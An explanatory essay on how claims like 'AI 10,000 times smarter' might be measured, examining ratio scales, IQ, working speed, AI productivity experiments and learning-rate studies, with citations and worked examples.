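# What "n times smarter" could mean: measuring intelligence multiples by speed, learning, knowledge, earnings and forecasting

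## What a multiple of intelligence requires

People often call one person twice as smart as another, or expect a machine a thousand times smarter than anybody alive. In the claim "A is n times smarter than B", n is the intelligence multiplier. A and B may each be a person, a group or an AI system, and B is the reference agent, which counts as 1. Ordinary intelligence tests cannot measure n, because their scores cannot be meaningfully multiplied. Other quantities might, such as how fast an agent works, how little practice it needs and how hard a problem it can solve. Whether any of them deserves the word "smarter" is disputed, and some critics hold that "n times smarter" has no exact meaning.

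### Ten thousand times, a thousand times

Masayoshi Son, chief executive of the Japanese technology investor SoftBank, has made the best-known claims of this kind. In June 2024 he predicted artificial general intelligence about ten times smarter than humans and then, within a decade, artificial superintelligence 10,000 times smarter (Robson, 2024, *AI 10,000-times smarter than humans will be here in a decade*). Alexandr Wang, Meta's chief AI officer, used a smaller number in a post on 22 November 2026, writing that he found it hard to imagine humanity keeping control of a superintelligence "1000x smarter and more capable than humans in every field" (Giella, 2026, *Meta AI chief makes dire warning over impact of superintelligence on humans*). Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, had just announced a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, a 167-year-old problem about prime numbers, made with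 the company's model Claude. *Superintelligence is arriving* (Lichtenberg, 2026) describes Wang's post as a response to that announcement.

Neither of them named a measure, and in Son's case the reference agent also changes between reports. Robson reports that Son compared the machine with "humans". Daniel (2024), in *SoftBank’s billionaire CEO says he was put on Earth*, reports the same 10,000 as a comparison with the most intelligent person on the planet. A year earlier, Reuters (2023) reported Son's prediction of general intelligence ten times greater than the sum total of all human intelligence. If intelligence adds up across people, ten times the sum for eight billion people is 80 billion times the average person. The "ten times" of 2023 is then eight million times larger than the "10,000 times" of 2024, if "humans" means an average human. If intelligence does not add up, there is no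 sum total to multiply by ten, and the 2023 claim is meaningless.

One prediction in an older speech by Son led to four different multipliers. At the Mobile World Congress in Barcelona in February 2017, Son predicted that computers would have an IQ of 10,000 in thirty years, 100 times the human average of 100 (Total Telecom, 2017). He also mentioned geniuses with an IQ of about 200, which would make the chip 50 times smarter than a genius. Press coverage added a third figure when Pressman (2017), in *Computers Will Be Smarter Than People In 30 Years, SoftBank CEO Says*, put the multiple at 1,000 times the average human. The fourth was a million and came from hardware. Sabin, in *There's a New Prediction for the Singularity*, explains that Son compared the transistors on a chip with the neurons in a brain, using 30 billion neurons where the usual estimate is 86 billion, and expected chips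 to improve a millionfold while brains stayed the same.

A charitable listener will take all these figures as emphasis, with "a thousand times" meaning "vastly". That reading suits Wang, whose worry about control would be the same at 500 times. It suits Son less well, because his 2024 argument that superintelligence would transform human life, while general intelligence would leave it much as it is, depended on the gap between ten and 10,000. Wallstreetcn's *软银CEO孙正义最新访谈* reports a later podcast interview in which the host brought up the 10,000 and Son answered that AI would become a thousand times smarter however one defines it. Whether that is true does depend on the definition. A pocket calculator passed a thousand times human speed at arithmetic long ago. But an ordinary adult can already play noughts and crosses perfectly, so no machine will ever get better results at it, let alone results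 a thousand times better, which is a problem for a claim about "every field".

### Ordinal, interval and ratio scales

Whether "n times" means anything depends on the type of scale used. *On the Theory of Scales of Measurement* (Stevens, 1946) sorts scales into four types. Nominal scales only attach labels, such as blood groups. Ordinal scales give only the order, as finishing places in a race do. The runner in tenth place did not necessarily take five times as long as the runner in second. On an interval scale, equal differences represent equal amounts, so going from 10 to 20 degrees Celsius is the same amount of warming as going from 20 to 30. A ratio scale also has a true zero, a point at which there is none of the thing being measured, and "twice as much" has a meaning only on this type of scale. Length, mass, duration and temperature in kelvin are all measured on ratio scales.

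The ratio of two temperatures depends on where the scale puts its zero. A day at 20°C has twice the Celsius reading of a day at 10°C, but in Fahrenheit the same two days are at 68 and 50 degrees, a ratio of 1.36. In kelvin they are at 293.15 and 283.15. Zero kelvin is the lowest possible temperature, so the kelvin ratio is the meaningful one, and it makes the warmer day about 3.5% hotter.

More generally, the test is which changes a scale can undergo without losing its meaning. *Absolutely Zero Evidence* (Vieland 2018) uses it to examine whether statisticians really measure the strength of evidence, and it applies unchanged to intelligence. An ordinal scale keeps its meaning under any relabelling that preserves order. An interval scale keeps its meaning when its values are multiplied by a positive constant and then shifted, as in the conversion from Celsius to Fahrenheit. A ratio scale allows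 only the multiplication. Any change beyond these turns an interval or ratio scale into what Vieland, borrowing a phrase, calls a rubber scale, on which the size of the unit varies from place to place. For example, taking natural logarithms of Fahrenheit readings shrinks the one-degree step from 99 to 100 to 0.01, but the step from 49 to 50 to 0.02.

The zero of a scale can be hard to find. Zero length is obvious, but the existence of a lowest temperature was in doubt for a long time. Guillaume Amontons inferred one by extrapolating to the point where the pressure of a gas would vanish, yet a century later Count Rumford still dismissed the search as futile. Physicists needed a theory of heat to settle the question, and better thermometers would not have been enough. There is no such theory of intelligence yet. Random guessing doesn't provide a consistent zero, because a guesser scores about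 25% on a test with four options per question and close to nothing on a test with open answers. A score of zero doesn't work either, because a five-year-old and a clever twelve-year-old would both get nothing right on a differential equations exam, though they are not equally smart. Vieland similarly objects that certain statistics stay at zero while the evidence changes, and so fail to track what they are meant to measure.

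### IQ as a rank and as a quotient

A modern IQ score expresses a person's rank among other people. A test publisher gives the test to a large sample of people, ranks their raw scores, and converts each rank to the value it would have on a bell-shaped normal curve with a mean of 100 and a standard deviation (a measure of spread) of 15. In symbols, IQ = 100 + 15z, where z is the number of standard deviations above the mean. An IQ of 100 is the middle of the ranking, and about two thirds of people score between 85 and 115. About one person in 2,300 scores 150 (z = 3.33) or higher.

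The mean and standard deviation of IQ scores are conventions, and other conventions give other ratios. With a mean of 500 and a standard deviation of 100, the same two people would score 500 and 833, and the abler one would be 1.67 times as smart. With a mean of 10 and a standard deviation of 3, they would score 10 and 20, and the ratio would be 2. If the publisher reported z-scores, the average person would score 0 and no ratio could be computed. An IQ of 150 is 1.5 times an IQ of 100 only in the sense that 15°C is 1.5 times 10°C. IQ may well be a weaker scale than Celsius, since some psychometricians argue that no scale of intelligence has equal intervals.

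A modern IQ expresses a person's rank among other people, which limits how high it can go. In a population of eight billion, the highest rank corresponds to an IQ of about 195. Son's 10,000 would lie 660 standard deviations above the mean, where the normal curve predicts one person in a population whose size has more than 94,000 digits. It therefore cannot be an IQ in the modern sense. The performance that earns a score of 100 also changes over time. Raw scores rose by the equivalent of roughly three IQ points a decade over much of the twentieth century, and publishers kept resetting the average to 100, so an average person would have scored about 115 on norms fifty years out of date.

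IQ was originally a ratio. In 1905, Alfred Binet and Théodore Simon published a test for French schoolchildren that examiners could use to find a child's mental age. A child who passed the tasks that six-year-olds usually pass, but no harder ones, had a mental age of six. William Stern, who coined the German term behind "IQ", proposed dividing mental age by actual age, and later testers multiplied the result by 100. A ten-year-old who performs like a typical fifteen-year-old has a ratio of 1.5 and so an IQ of 150. Both ages are in years, which have a true zero and a fixed length, so 1.5 is a proper ratio and would be the same in months or any other unit of time.

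The quotient is a ratio of times. A child with a quotient of 150 has come as far in ten years as a typical child comes in fifteen. That roughly means the child learns one and a half times as fast, though children gain much more new ability in a year at five than in a year at fifteen. The method fails for adults because average performance stops rising around the end of adolescence and later declines on some kinds of problem. A typical forty-year-old who performs like a typical twenty-year-old would get a quotient of 50, which is absurd. A brilliant forty-year-old would need a mental age of 60 to reach 150, but typical sixty-year-olds don't perform brilliantly. Testers therefore replaced the ratio with the ranking, which works at any age.

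### Three conditions

A usable multiplier needs a true zero, so that division makes sense, and a fixed unit, so that a step means the same at the bottom of the scale as at the top. The quantity it measures must also be closely linked to what people mean by "smart", a condition that is easy to forget because no formula contains it. Francis Galton, who opened a mental testing centre in London in the 1880s, looked for a connection between intelligence and traits such as reflexes, grip strength and head size. Head size meets the first two conditions, but Galton could not show the connection and eventually abandoned the research. Son's transistor count also lacks a close link to intelligence.

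IQ is reasonably well linked to what people call smart, since it helps predict school results, job performance and income. But it lacks the true zero, and perhaps the constant unit, that a multiple requires. The scores most closely related to intelligence can't be meaningfully divided, so a multiple usually has to be calculated from something less closely related to it. Most of the disagreement about intelligence multipliers comes down to this trade-off.

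### Dividing A by B, or counting copies of B

The multiple n can be either a direct ratio or an equivalent number. A direct ratio is the same quantity measured in A and B, with A's result divided by B's. If A reads 600 words a minute and B reads 300, A reads twice as fast. An equivalent number is how many copies of B, or how much more of B's time or data, it would take to match A. Mental age is an equivalent number because it is the number of years a typical child needs to match the child being tested.

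The equivalent number, like James Watt's rating of steam engines in horses, is attractive because it doesn't require a ratio scale for performance itself. We only need to judge when two performances are equally good, which an ordinal scale allows. The multiple is then a multiple of people, hours or examples, all of which have a zero and a unit.

Counting how many Bs it takes to match A requires a rule for combining the Bs. If A lifts 200 kilograms and B lifts 100, two Bs can share the load and match A. If A clears two metres in the high jump and B clears one, no number of Bs can match A, and the equivalent number is infinite or undefined. Intellectual work includes both kinds of task. Equivalent numbers also don't always multiply as ratios of speed do. If A reads twice as fast as B, and B three times as fast as C, then A reads six times as fast as C. But if two Bs match A and three Cs match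 B, six Cs may not match A, because they may get in each other's way or all make the same mistake.

Taking a direct ratio still involves a choice, even when the scale has a true zero. Suppose A answers 99% of the questions on a test correctly and B answers 90%.

| Quantity | A | B | A's advantage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct answers per 100 | 99 | 90 | 1.1 times as many |
| Errors per 100 | 1 | 10 | 10 times fewer |
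| Odds of a correct answer | 99 to 1 | 9 to 1 | 11 times as high |

All three rows correctly compare quantities that have a true zero. Zero means no correct answers in one row and no errors in another. The odds divide correct answers by errors, so they give a ratio of 11 whether one starts from correct answers or from errors. The choice of row should depend on how the answers will be used. If each correct answer earns a dollar, A is worth 1.1 times as much as B. If somebody has to find and fix each error, B creates ten times as much work as A. If the questions are steps in a long calculation that a single error would ruin, the gap grows with the number of steps. Over 50 independent steps, A succeeds about 60% of the time and B about 0.5%, a ratio of 117.

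The equivalent number, meaning how many copies of B it takes to match A, gives yet another multiple for the same pair. If the questions are yes-or-no and B's errors fall at random, five independent copies of B taking a majority vote reach 99.1%, so it takes five Bs to match A. If B's errors come from not knowing part of the subject, every copy makes the same errors, and no number of copies would match A.

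The choice of row also determines how large a multiplier can be. If the reference agent B scores 90%, no agent can be more than 1.11 times better by correct answers, because the maximum score is 100%. Wang's "1000x" would therefore be impossible by that measure. Counted by errors, the multiplier has no limit. A system that scores 99.99% is 1,000 times better than B, so "1000x" would be an ordinary result on an easy test.

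The candidates for a multiplier, all of which apply in principle to people, groups and AI systems, are these:

- working speed: how long A and B take over the same task
- learning rate, or sample efficiency: how little data or practice an agent needs to reach a given level of performance
- stored knowledge: how much an agent knows
- earnings and output: what an agent's work brings in, or how much of it there is
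- forecasting accuracy, in the form of an equivalent group size: the number of reference forecasters whose combined forecast is as accurate as the agent's own
- the difficulty of the problems an agent solves, in terms of task length, bits of difficulty or computing power

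## Working n times faster

If A finishes a task in one day and B takes ten days, A works ten times as fast. This multiple is meaningful because time has a true zero and a fixed unit. Computing it requires only a clock and a way to tell that the two results are equally good, not a theory of intelligence.

In the 2014 book *Superintelligence*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom called the extreme case a speed superintelligence, which can do everything a human mind can do, but much faster. *Superintelligence 5*, a reading-group summary of the relevant chapter, lists it beside collective superintelligence, which consists of many smaller minds, and quality superintelligence, which can do intellectual work that humans in practice can't. Speed is the easiest of these to multiply. *Superintelligence 5* notes that it is much less obvious how to multiply the quality of a mind by a particular factor. A human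 mind running a thousand times faster would finish an eight-hour working day in 29 seconds and a forty-year career in about two weeks. If it asked a colleague a question and got the answer a minute later, the wait would feel like almost 17 hours.

### Reaction time

The American psychologist Arthur Jensen also wanted to measure human ability in seconds. In *Clocking the Mind* (2006), he argued that IQ scores only compare people with each other, while response times put mental ability on a ratio scale. In his experiments, participants rested a finger on a home button. When one of up to eight lights came on, they lifted the finger and pressed the button next to that light. Jensen called the time from the light to the lift reaction time, and the time from the lift to the press movement time.

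People with higher IQs tend to react faster. Ian Deary, Geoff Der and Graeme Ford (2001) tested 900 Scots in their fifties and found a correlation of −0.31 between intelligence scores and simple reaction time, in which people press one button as soon as a signal appears. The correlation was −0.49 when people had to choose between four buttons. Correlations in many other studies are weaker, at around −0.2 to −0.4. Even at −0.49, differences in reaction time account for only about a quarter of the variation in test scores.

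The range of human reaction times is also narrow. Most healthy young adults press the button 0.2 to 0.3 seconds after the signal. Sprinting officials treat a start within 0.1 seconds of the gun as a false start, assuming that nobody can hear and react that quickly. No person will ever be ten times as fast as the average on this measure. If the standard deviation of choice reaction times is 15% of the average, a correlation of −0.49 between IQ and reaction time implies that people with an IQ of 130 respond about 15% sooner than average, which makes them 1.17 times as fast.

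Jensen's ratio also depends on what the measured time includes. If A responds in 0.2 seconds and B in 0.3, A responds 1.5 times as fast. But nerves and muscles take up part of each time. If they take 0.1 seconds in each person, A thinks for 0.1 seconds and B for 0.2, so A thinks twice as fast. Response time has a true zero, but nobody knows exactly which part of it is thought. A faster response also doesn't necessarily mean greater intelligence, since a housefly dodges a swatter faster than any person could press a button.

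### Fixed quality or fixed time

Timing whole tasks gets closer to what people mean by "smart". A tester can compare how long it takes to reach a set quality, or how good the work is after a set time. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, made the first kind of comparison in *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026). It randomly assigned people to one of two Anthropic models, Opus 4.6 or the newer Fable 5, and gave everyone eight hours to make the same program run faster. People with Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours to match what people with Opus 4.6 achieved in eight, a multiplier of 1.8.

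Comparing the quality after a fixed time would usually give a different number, because twice the time rarely brings twice the quality. Suppose A proofreads four times as fast as B, and the number of errors each finds grows with the square root of the time spent. B finds 10 errors in one hour and 20 in four hours, while A finds 20 in one hour. A is four times as good measured by the time needed to find 20 errors, but only twice as good measured by the errors found in an hour. If the text has just 10 errors, both find all of them within an hour and the ratio is one. For jobs without partial credit, the ratio can instead be larger than the difference in speed. If A needs one hour to complete a proof and B needs four, then after an hour A has a proof and B has nothing, so the ratio is infinite.

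A fixed time can also reward guessing. Hernández-Orallo, in *On Evaluating Agent Performance in a Fixed Period of Time*, imagines students who spend half an hour on exercises about an unfamiliar subject:

| Student | Exercises | Correct | Share correct | Correct per hour |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Steady | 15 | 10 | 67% | 20 |
| Quick | 42 | 18 | 43% | 36 |
| Slow | 5 | 4 | 80% | 8 |
| Guessing | 5,000 | 50 | 1% | 100 |

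The guesser gets 12.5 times as many correct answers per hour as the slow student, who has actually learned the subject, but the slow student's share of correct answers is 80 times as high. A score that combines speed and accuracy can still put a guesser first. If we multiply the share correct by the square root of the exercises attempted per hour, the quick student leads with 3.9 and the guesser gets 1, but a guesser 25 times as fast would lead with 5. Hernández-Orallo concludes that whenever a score rises with speed, some very fast and nearly random agent can beat everybody else. The proposed remedy is to set penalties so that guessing scores zero on average at any speed, and then to average over answers instead of hours, but the score then depends much less on speed. A simpler way to get a speed multiplier is to require a fixed quality, such as 80% correct, which the guesser never reaches.

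### Waiting

Someone who thinks ten times faster still has to wait for a bacterial culture to grow or a colleague to reply. Let s be the share of B's working time that goes on waiting that thought cannot shorten. The remaining 1 − s is thinking, which an agent n times faster finishes in (1 − s)/n. The whole job therefore speeds up by

1 / (s + (1 − s)/n).

Computer engineers call this Amdahl's law, after Gene Amdahl, who made the argument in 1967 about computers with several processors. Take a ten-day job with two days of waiting, so that s = 0.2. An agent that thinks ten times faster needs 0.8 days for the thinking and still waits two days, so it finishes in 2.8 days, which is 3.6 times as fast. No agent can finish in less than the two days of waiting, so the speed-up can't exceed 5.

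| Share of waiting | Thinks 10 times faster | 100 times | 1,000 times | Limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 9.2 | 50 | 91 | 100 |
| 20% | 3.6 | 4.8 | 4.98 | 5 |
| 50% | 1.8 | 1.98 | 2.0 | 2 |

If waiting takes up 20% of a job, a mind that is 1,000 times faster finishes less than 4% sooner than one that is 100 times faster, so a tester who sees only the finished jobs could hardly tell them apart. Alexandr Wang's "1000x" in every field would be especially hard to achieve in this sense. A mind that is 1,000 times faster could do a job 500 times faster only if waiting took up no more than about a thousandth of the job, or about two and a half minutes of a forty-hour week.

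The formula assumes that the waiting stays the same when the thinking speeds up, but Chen and Stratton (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence in the Firm*, found that faster coding made the wait longer. Using data on software engineers at 718 firms, they compared firms that adopted AI coding tools earlier with firms that adopted them later or not at all. AI agents, which carry out coding tasks semi-independently, raised the number of lines of code by 30%. But the number of completed work items did not rise significantly, and the data rule out an increase of more than 12%. Colleagues have to review new code before a firm can use it, and reviews took longer, drew more comments and sent more code back for revision.

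The formula also assumes that the job stays the same, but people change what they do when part of their work gets faster. METR (2026) gives the example of an engineer who spends four hours a day on documents and four on code changes, which take an hour each. AI then halves the time per code change, and the engineer keeps the same hours but makes eight changes instead of four. The old day's work would now take six hours instead of eight, a speed-up of 1.33, as the formula predicts for s = 0.5 and n = 2. The new day's work takes eight hours with AI and would have taken twelve without it, a speed-up of 1.5. If the value of a day's work is the square root of documents times changes, it rises by a factor of 1.41. If code changes become five times faster instead of two, the three figures are 1.67, 3 and 2.24.

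Measurements based on the new work therefore tend to be high. The research institute Epoch AI studied 7,524 code changes in OpenAI's public Codex project and found a small but growing share of days on which one contributor produced more than an experienced engineer could in 24 hours without AI. AI models estimated how long the work would have taken without AI, and some of it may be work that nobody would have done by hand.

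Kwa (2026), a researcher at METR, applied the same economics to a much larger change. Anthropic had reported that its contributors were adding eight times as much code per day as in 2021–2024. If researchers used to spend half their time on code, and the other half were a strict bottleneck, their output could at most double, and they would have no use for more than twice the code. An eightfold rise suggests that the bottleneck isn't strict. Under standard models of production, research output would then be about 2.8 times its old level, roughly the square root of eight. Kwa's central estimate is about 2.5, but the figure could be lower if AI writes longer code for the same purpose or if researchers produce a lot of barely useful code.

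### Clock speed and thinking speed

Comparing the hardware of AI and brains is easier than comparing their speed on tasks, but less direct. A synapse, the junction between two brain cells, typically fires 1 to 100 times a second, while an AI chip's clock ticks about a billion times a second. That makes the chip at least ten million times faster, and Bostrom uses the same figure for the components of digital minds.

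But a chip does very little in one tick. *Processor clock speeds are not how fast AIs think* adds up the delays on Nvidia's A100, a chip from 2020. Getting a number from the nearest memory takes about 30 ticks. A matrix multiplication, the main operation in a language model, takes at least 4.5 microseconds, and around 100 microseconds to make good use of the chip. A large model does about 200 of them in sequence to produce one token, which is a word or part of a word. At 100 microseconds each, that comes to 20 milliseconds per token, or 50 tokens a second. The chip can serve many users during those 20 milliseconds, but each user's text arrives one token at a time, because every token depends on the ones before it.

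Fifty tokens are about 37 words. Specialised hardware can go much faster, and the chip company Cerebras reported more than 2,000 tokens a second for a mid-sized open model in 2024. The table compares both rates with typical human ones:

| Human activity | Words per minute | Model at 50 tokens a second | Model at 2,000 tokens a second |
|---|---|---|---|
| Silent reading | 240 | 9 times as fast | 375 times |
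| Typing | 40 | 56 times | 2,250 times |

These multipliers are large, but far below ten million. They also measure how fast a model produces text, not how fast it solves problems. Many models write long chains of reasoning before they answer. At 50 tokens a second, 10,000 tokens of reasoning take more than three minutes, so a mathematician who sees the answer in one minute is faster. The fair comparison for AI, too, is the time to a finished result.

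### Developers with and without AI

METR ran the best-known experiment of this kind in early 2025 (Becker, Rush and colleagues, *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity*, 2025). It recruited 16 developers who had worked on their software projects for five years on average. The developers listed 246 real tasks of about two hours each, and a simulated coin flip determined whether they could use AI on each one. When allowed AI, most used the code editor Cursor with Claude 3.5 or 3.7 Sonnet, then leading models. The experiment came close to measuring time to a fixed quality, because the developers defined the tasks before the coin flip and all code had to meet the same high project standards. The reference agent was a developer without AI.

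| | Change in time with AI | Speed multiplier |
|---|---|---|
| Economists' forecast | −39% | 1.64 |
| Machine learning experts' forecast | −38% | 1.61 |
| Developers' forecast | −24% | 1.32 |
| Developers' estimate afterwards | −20% | 1.25 |
| Measured | +19% | 0.84 |

The developers worked more slowly with AI and didn't notice, even though the model could write code much faster than any of them could type. Screen recordings showed that they spent less time writing code and looking things up, but more time prompting the AI, waiting for it and checking its work. They accepted fewer than 44% of its suggestions. They also knew their projects very well, which left less for the AI to add, and Becker and colleagues warn against applying the result to unfamiliar or small projects.

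Newer tools probably reversed the result, but METR had trouble measuring by how much. Starting in August 2025, METR (2026) repeated the experiment with 57 developers. The ten who had been in the first study took 18% less time with AI (confidence interval 38% less to 9% more), and the new recruits took 4% less (15% less to 9% more). *Assessing heterogeneity in METR's late 2025 developer productivity experiment* (TFD, 2026) reanalysed the data and estimated a speed-up of 6% overall and 12% on the tasks that developers had expected AI to shorten substantially.

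METR considers its figures unreliable, mainly because the experiment missed some developers and tasks. Some developers declined to take part because they no longer wanted to work without AI. Between 30% and 50% of participants held back some tasks for the same reason. One avoided tasks that would take two hours with AI and 20 hours without, so the experiment may have missed tenfold speed-ups. Developers who ran several AI agents at once also found it hard to say how long any one task had taken. The later pilot with Opus 4.6 and Fable 5 avoids the problem of missing developers and tasks, since everybody does the same task and nobody has to work without AI. But the pilot's figure of 1.8 comes from comparing people using one model with people using the other, so it does not show how much either model helps.

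Asking people how much faster they work with AI is easier than measuring it, but their answers are hard to trust. When METR (2026) surveyed 349 technical workers early in 2026, the median respondent reported working three times as fast with AI. Median estimates of the value of their work were lower, at 1.4 to 2 times its value without AI. METR's own staff, who knew about the gap between believed and measured speed in the first experiment, reported smaller gains in value than any other group.

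The speed of a whole company is harder to measure, even with good access. For METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), a small team examined internal data and interviewed employees. Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, reports METR's estimate that Anthropic was improving its models on well-defined tasks at about twice its previous pace. The figure ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 depending on how one analyses the benchmarks, and Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative. A pace of improvement is progress divided by time, and benchmark progress, unlike time, may have no fixed unit, which probably explains some of the range.

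### Fast but dull minds

Anthropic sells its model Fable 5.2 at two speeds, and customers who pay double get their output 2.5 times faster (Mowshowitz, 2026, *Fable 5.2 is the New Bazooka*). Both speeds use the same model, which makes the same kinds of mistakes at either speed, so it would be odd to call the faster version 2.5 times smarter.

The main objection to speed as a measure of intelligence is that a fast, dull mind may never reach what a slow, able one does. The science-fiction writer and mathematician Vernor Vinge asked in 1993 whether a dog's mind, run at very high speed for the equivalent of a thousand years, would ever arrive at a human insight. A commenter on *Processor clock speeds are not how fast AIs think* makes the same point about an AI that faces a trick beyond its understanding and "fails to comprehend again and again, very fast". Speed helps only an agent that has some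 chance of success on each attempt. Even then, if A works 1,000 times faster than B but succeeds once in a million attempts, while B succeeds every time, A will on average take 1,000 times longer.

Bostrom's definition avoids part of the objection, because a speed superintelligence can by definition do whatever a human mind can. A speed multiplier is well defined among agents that can all do the job, but it doesn't apply to jobs that only one of them can do. Bostrom also argues that the forms of superintelligence differ in direct reach, meaning the tasks each can do as it is, but may have the same indirect reach, because each could eventually create the others. A human-level mind running a thousand times faster could use its extra centuries to design a qualitatively better mind. This requires the fast mind to be good enough to do the research, which may well be true of Bostrom's, since it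 starts at the human level, but is not true of Vinge's dog.

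## Learning n times faster

Someone who plays decent chess after ten games seems smarter than someone who needs a hundred, even if both end up equally good and take equally long to move. On this view, intelligence is the rate at which experience becomes skill. The multiplier compares sample efficiency, which is measured in games, examples or practice questions rather than seconds, so a faster chip doesn't change it. Vinge's dog can't learn algebra from any number of lessons, so its sample efficiency in algebra is zero.

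### Chollet's definition

In *On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019), the AI researcher François Chollet defined a system's intelligence as "a measure of its skill-acquisition efficiency over a scope of tasks". The measure takes into account what the system knew beforehand, how much experience it had and how far the tasks differ from what it practised. Chollet argues that skill alone is poor evidence of intelligence, because with enough built-in knowledge or training data, developers can make a program do almost any one task well even if it is useless at the next.

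In outline, the formula is

intelligence = average over tasks of (value × skill × difficulty) / (priors + experience).

Value is how much we care about a task, which Chollet admits is subjective. Difficulty, priors and experience are all defined relative to the shortest computer program that does the task well enough. Priors are the fraction of that program the learner's initial state already supplies. Experience is the relevant new information the learner receives, in the same unit. Difficulty is the fraction still missing given both the learner's initial state and the simplest program that handles the practice examples. It is zero if that simple program also passes the final test, since the learner then has nothing to generalise.

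Suppose two students start with half of what they need to know, so their priors are 0.5, and each lesson contains another twentieth. The fast student absorbs everything the first time and finishes after ten lessons, with an experience of 0.5. The slow student has to see the same material ten times, so needs 100 lessons and ends up with an experience of 5. Chollet's formula adds each student's priors to their experience, giving totals of 1 and 5.5, so the fast student is only 5.5 times as intelligent despite needing a tenth of the lessons.

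Nobody can calculate these numbers for a real person or AI system, because there is no general method for finding the shortest program that does something, only ways of finding short ones. Hernández-Orallo (2026) writes in *Artificiality's First Exam* that the formalism "plays no operative role" in the tests that grew out of Chollet's paper. Chollet also gives a more practical rule, which is to compare agents that can learn the same tasks and start with similar knowledge by counting how much experience each needs to reach a fixed level of skill. This gives an equivalent number, like mental age.

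Chollet offers the definition as a useful one among many. *On a measure of intelligence* (2024), a commentary in dialogue form, accepts that efficient learning is a manifestation of intelligence but questions whether it is all of it. A doctor might take twice as long as the other students to qualify, yet go on to make fewer wrong diagnoses than any of them. Measured by learning rate, the doctor would be half as smart as the others, but most patients would disagree.

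### Less data or better results

A learning curve shows how errors fall with practice, and one pair of curves gives two different multiples: how much less data A needs for the same performance, and how much better A performs after the same data. In many tasks, errors fall roughly as a power of the amount of data:

error = c × N^(−a),

where N is the number of examples, c is a constant and a says how steeply the curve falls. Suppose A's error is always half of B's. After the same data, A is twice as good. To compare the data they need, we set A's error after N_A examples equal to B's error after N_B:

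½ × c × N_A^(−a) = c × N_B^(−a), so N_B / N_A = 2^(1/a).

| Steepness a | A's advantage after the same data | Data B needs to match A |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 times fewer errors | 2 times as much |
| 0.5 | 2 times | 4 times |
| 0.25 | 2 times | 16 times |
| 0.1 | 2 times | 1,024 times |

With a = 0.5, A needs a quarter of B's data, and with a = 0.1 it needs about a thousandth. In the last row, A can correctly be called either 2 times or 1,024 times better at learning. A hospital that has to pay for every labelled X-ray would care about the 1,024, while a student with an exam on Friday would care about the 2.

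Some real learning curves are as flat as the one in the last row. In 2020, Jared Kaplan and colleagues at OpenAI found that a language model's loss, which measures how badly it predicts the next word, is proportional to the amount of data raised to the power −0.095. Halving the loss therefore takes about 1,500 times as much data. Two years later, Jordan Hoffmann and colleagues at DeepMind subtracted the loss that no model could avoid, since text is partly unpredictable, and found an exponent of about −0.28 for the rest. Halving that part takes only about 12 times as much data. The studies differ in other ways too, but much of the gap comes from whether they subtract the unavoidable loss.

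Individual people may not follow a power law. *Revisiting the Regularity of Student Learning Rate* (Lee, Klotz and colleagues, 2026) cites an argument that each person's curve is closer to an exponential, and that the power law appears when researchers average many people. If B's error halves every 100 examples and A's is always half of B's, then A is always 100 examples ahead. B needs 200 examples to match A's error after 100, or twice as many, but 1,000 to match A's error after 900, or about 1.1 times as many. If A's error instead halves every 50 examples, A always needs half as much data as B to reach any given error, but B's error grows from 2 times A's after 100 examples to 1,024 times A's after 1,000. A learning multiplier therefore needs a stated level of performance or amount of data, and often both.

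### Students who practise the same skills

Kenneth Koedinger and colleagues at Carnegie Mellon University hoped to find fast learners and study how they learned. Their 2023 paper, *An Astonishing Regularity in Student Learning Rate*, reports that they found hardly any. They used 27 datasets with 1.3 million practice attempts by nearly 7,000 students, from primary school to university. The students had practised mathematics, languages, science and computer science with tutoring programs, online courses and educational games.

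The researchers fitted a straight line to each student's progress on each skill:

log-odds of a correct answer = start + rate × number of earlier attempts.

Starting performance and rate of improvement both vary across students and skills. According to Lee and colleagues, the typical student started at about 65% correct and gained 0.09 log-odds per attempt. Log-odds are the natural logarithm of the odds, which is 0 for a 50% chance of success and 1.39 for 80%. The middle half of the students spanned 0.83 log-odds in where they started, but only 0.018 log-odds per attempt in how fast they improved.

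| Students differ in | Attempts to reach 80%, 25th percentile | 75th percentile | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting knowledge | 13 | 4 | 3.3 |
| Learning rate | 8 | 7 | 1.1 |

Koedinger concluded that gaps in achievement come from unequal opportunities to learn. But if intelligence is the rate of learning, as Chollet defines it, and students learn at almost the same rate, then they are almost equally intelligent, which few teachers would accept. The programs may partly explain the similar rates. Carnegie Mellon University's *The Myth of the Fast Learner* stresses that they create favourable conditions, with active practice and immediate feedback. They also divide a subject into small skills, which probably leaves students little of the generalising that Chollet wanted to measure.

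Other studies have found the same pattern. Simpson, Norberg and Fancsali (2024), in *Replicating an "Astonishing Regularity in Student Learning Rate"*, applied the model to more than 15,000 students using the tutoring program MATHia for six mathematics topics. Their figures imply that a student at the 75th percentile learned roughly 1.04 to 1.3 times as fast as one at the 25th, depending on the topic. *Mathematics Matters or Maybe Not*, a study of general chemistry courses, found nearly parallel learning curves for students who started at very different levels. *Evaluating Individual Differences in Implicit Perceptual-Motor Learning* reports four experiments in which people picked up movement sequences without trying to. Nobody was consistently better at this than others, although the same people differed reliably in processing speed and working memory.

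Skycak, a mathematics teacher, disputes in the blog post *Critique of Paper* that the learning rates are similar. Skycak calculates that students at the 75th percentile gain twice as many log-odds per question as those at the 25th. That is hard to reconcile with the medians above, which imply rates of about 0.099 and 0.081, a ratio of 1.2.

Skycak's other, more serious objection is that Koedinger's attempts begin after the student has read a text or heard a lecture, so anything learned from it counts as starting knowledge. Suppose two students hear the same lecture. One then gets 75% of questions right and needs three or four more questions to reach 80%, while the other gets 55% right and needs 13. Their rates are 0.08 and 0.09 log-odds per question, so by Koedinger's measure the student who needed 13 questions learns slightly faster. If both knew equally little before the lecture, most people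 would say the other student learns faster. Skycak also describes a pupil who learned calculus from about 400 problems and got the top mark in the exam. Students in a class had solved about 4,000 problems each for the same exam and averaged 3.6 out of 5. That is a tenfold difference in practice, but this is a single case, and the pupil was exceptional and also had weekly private lessons.

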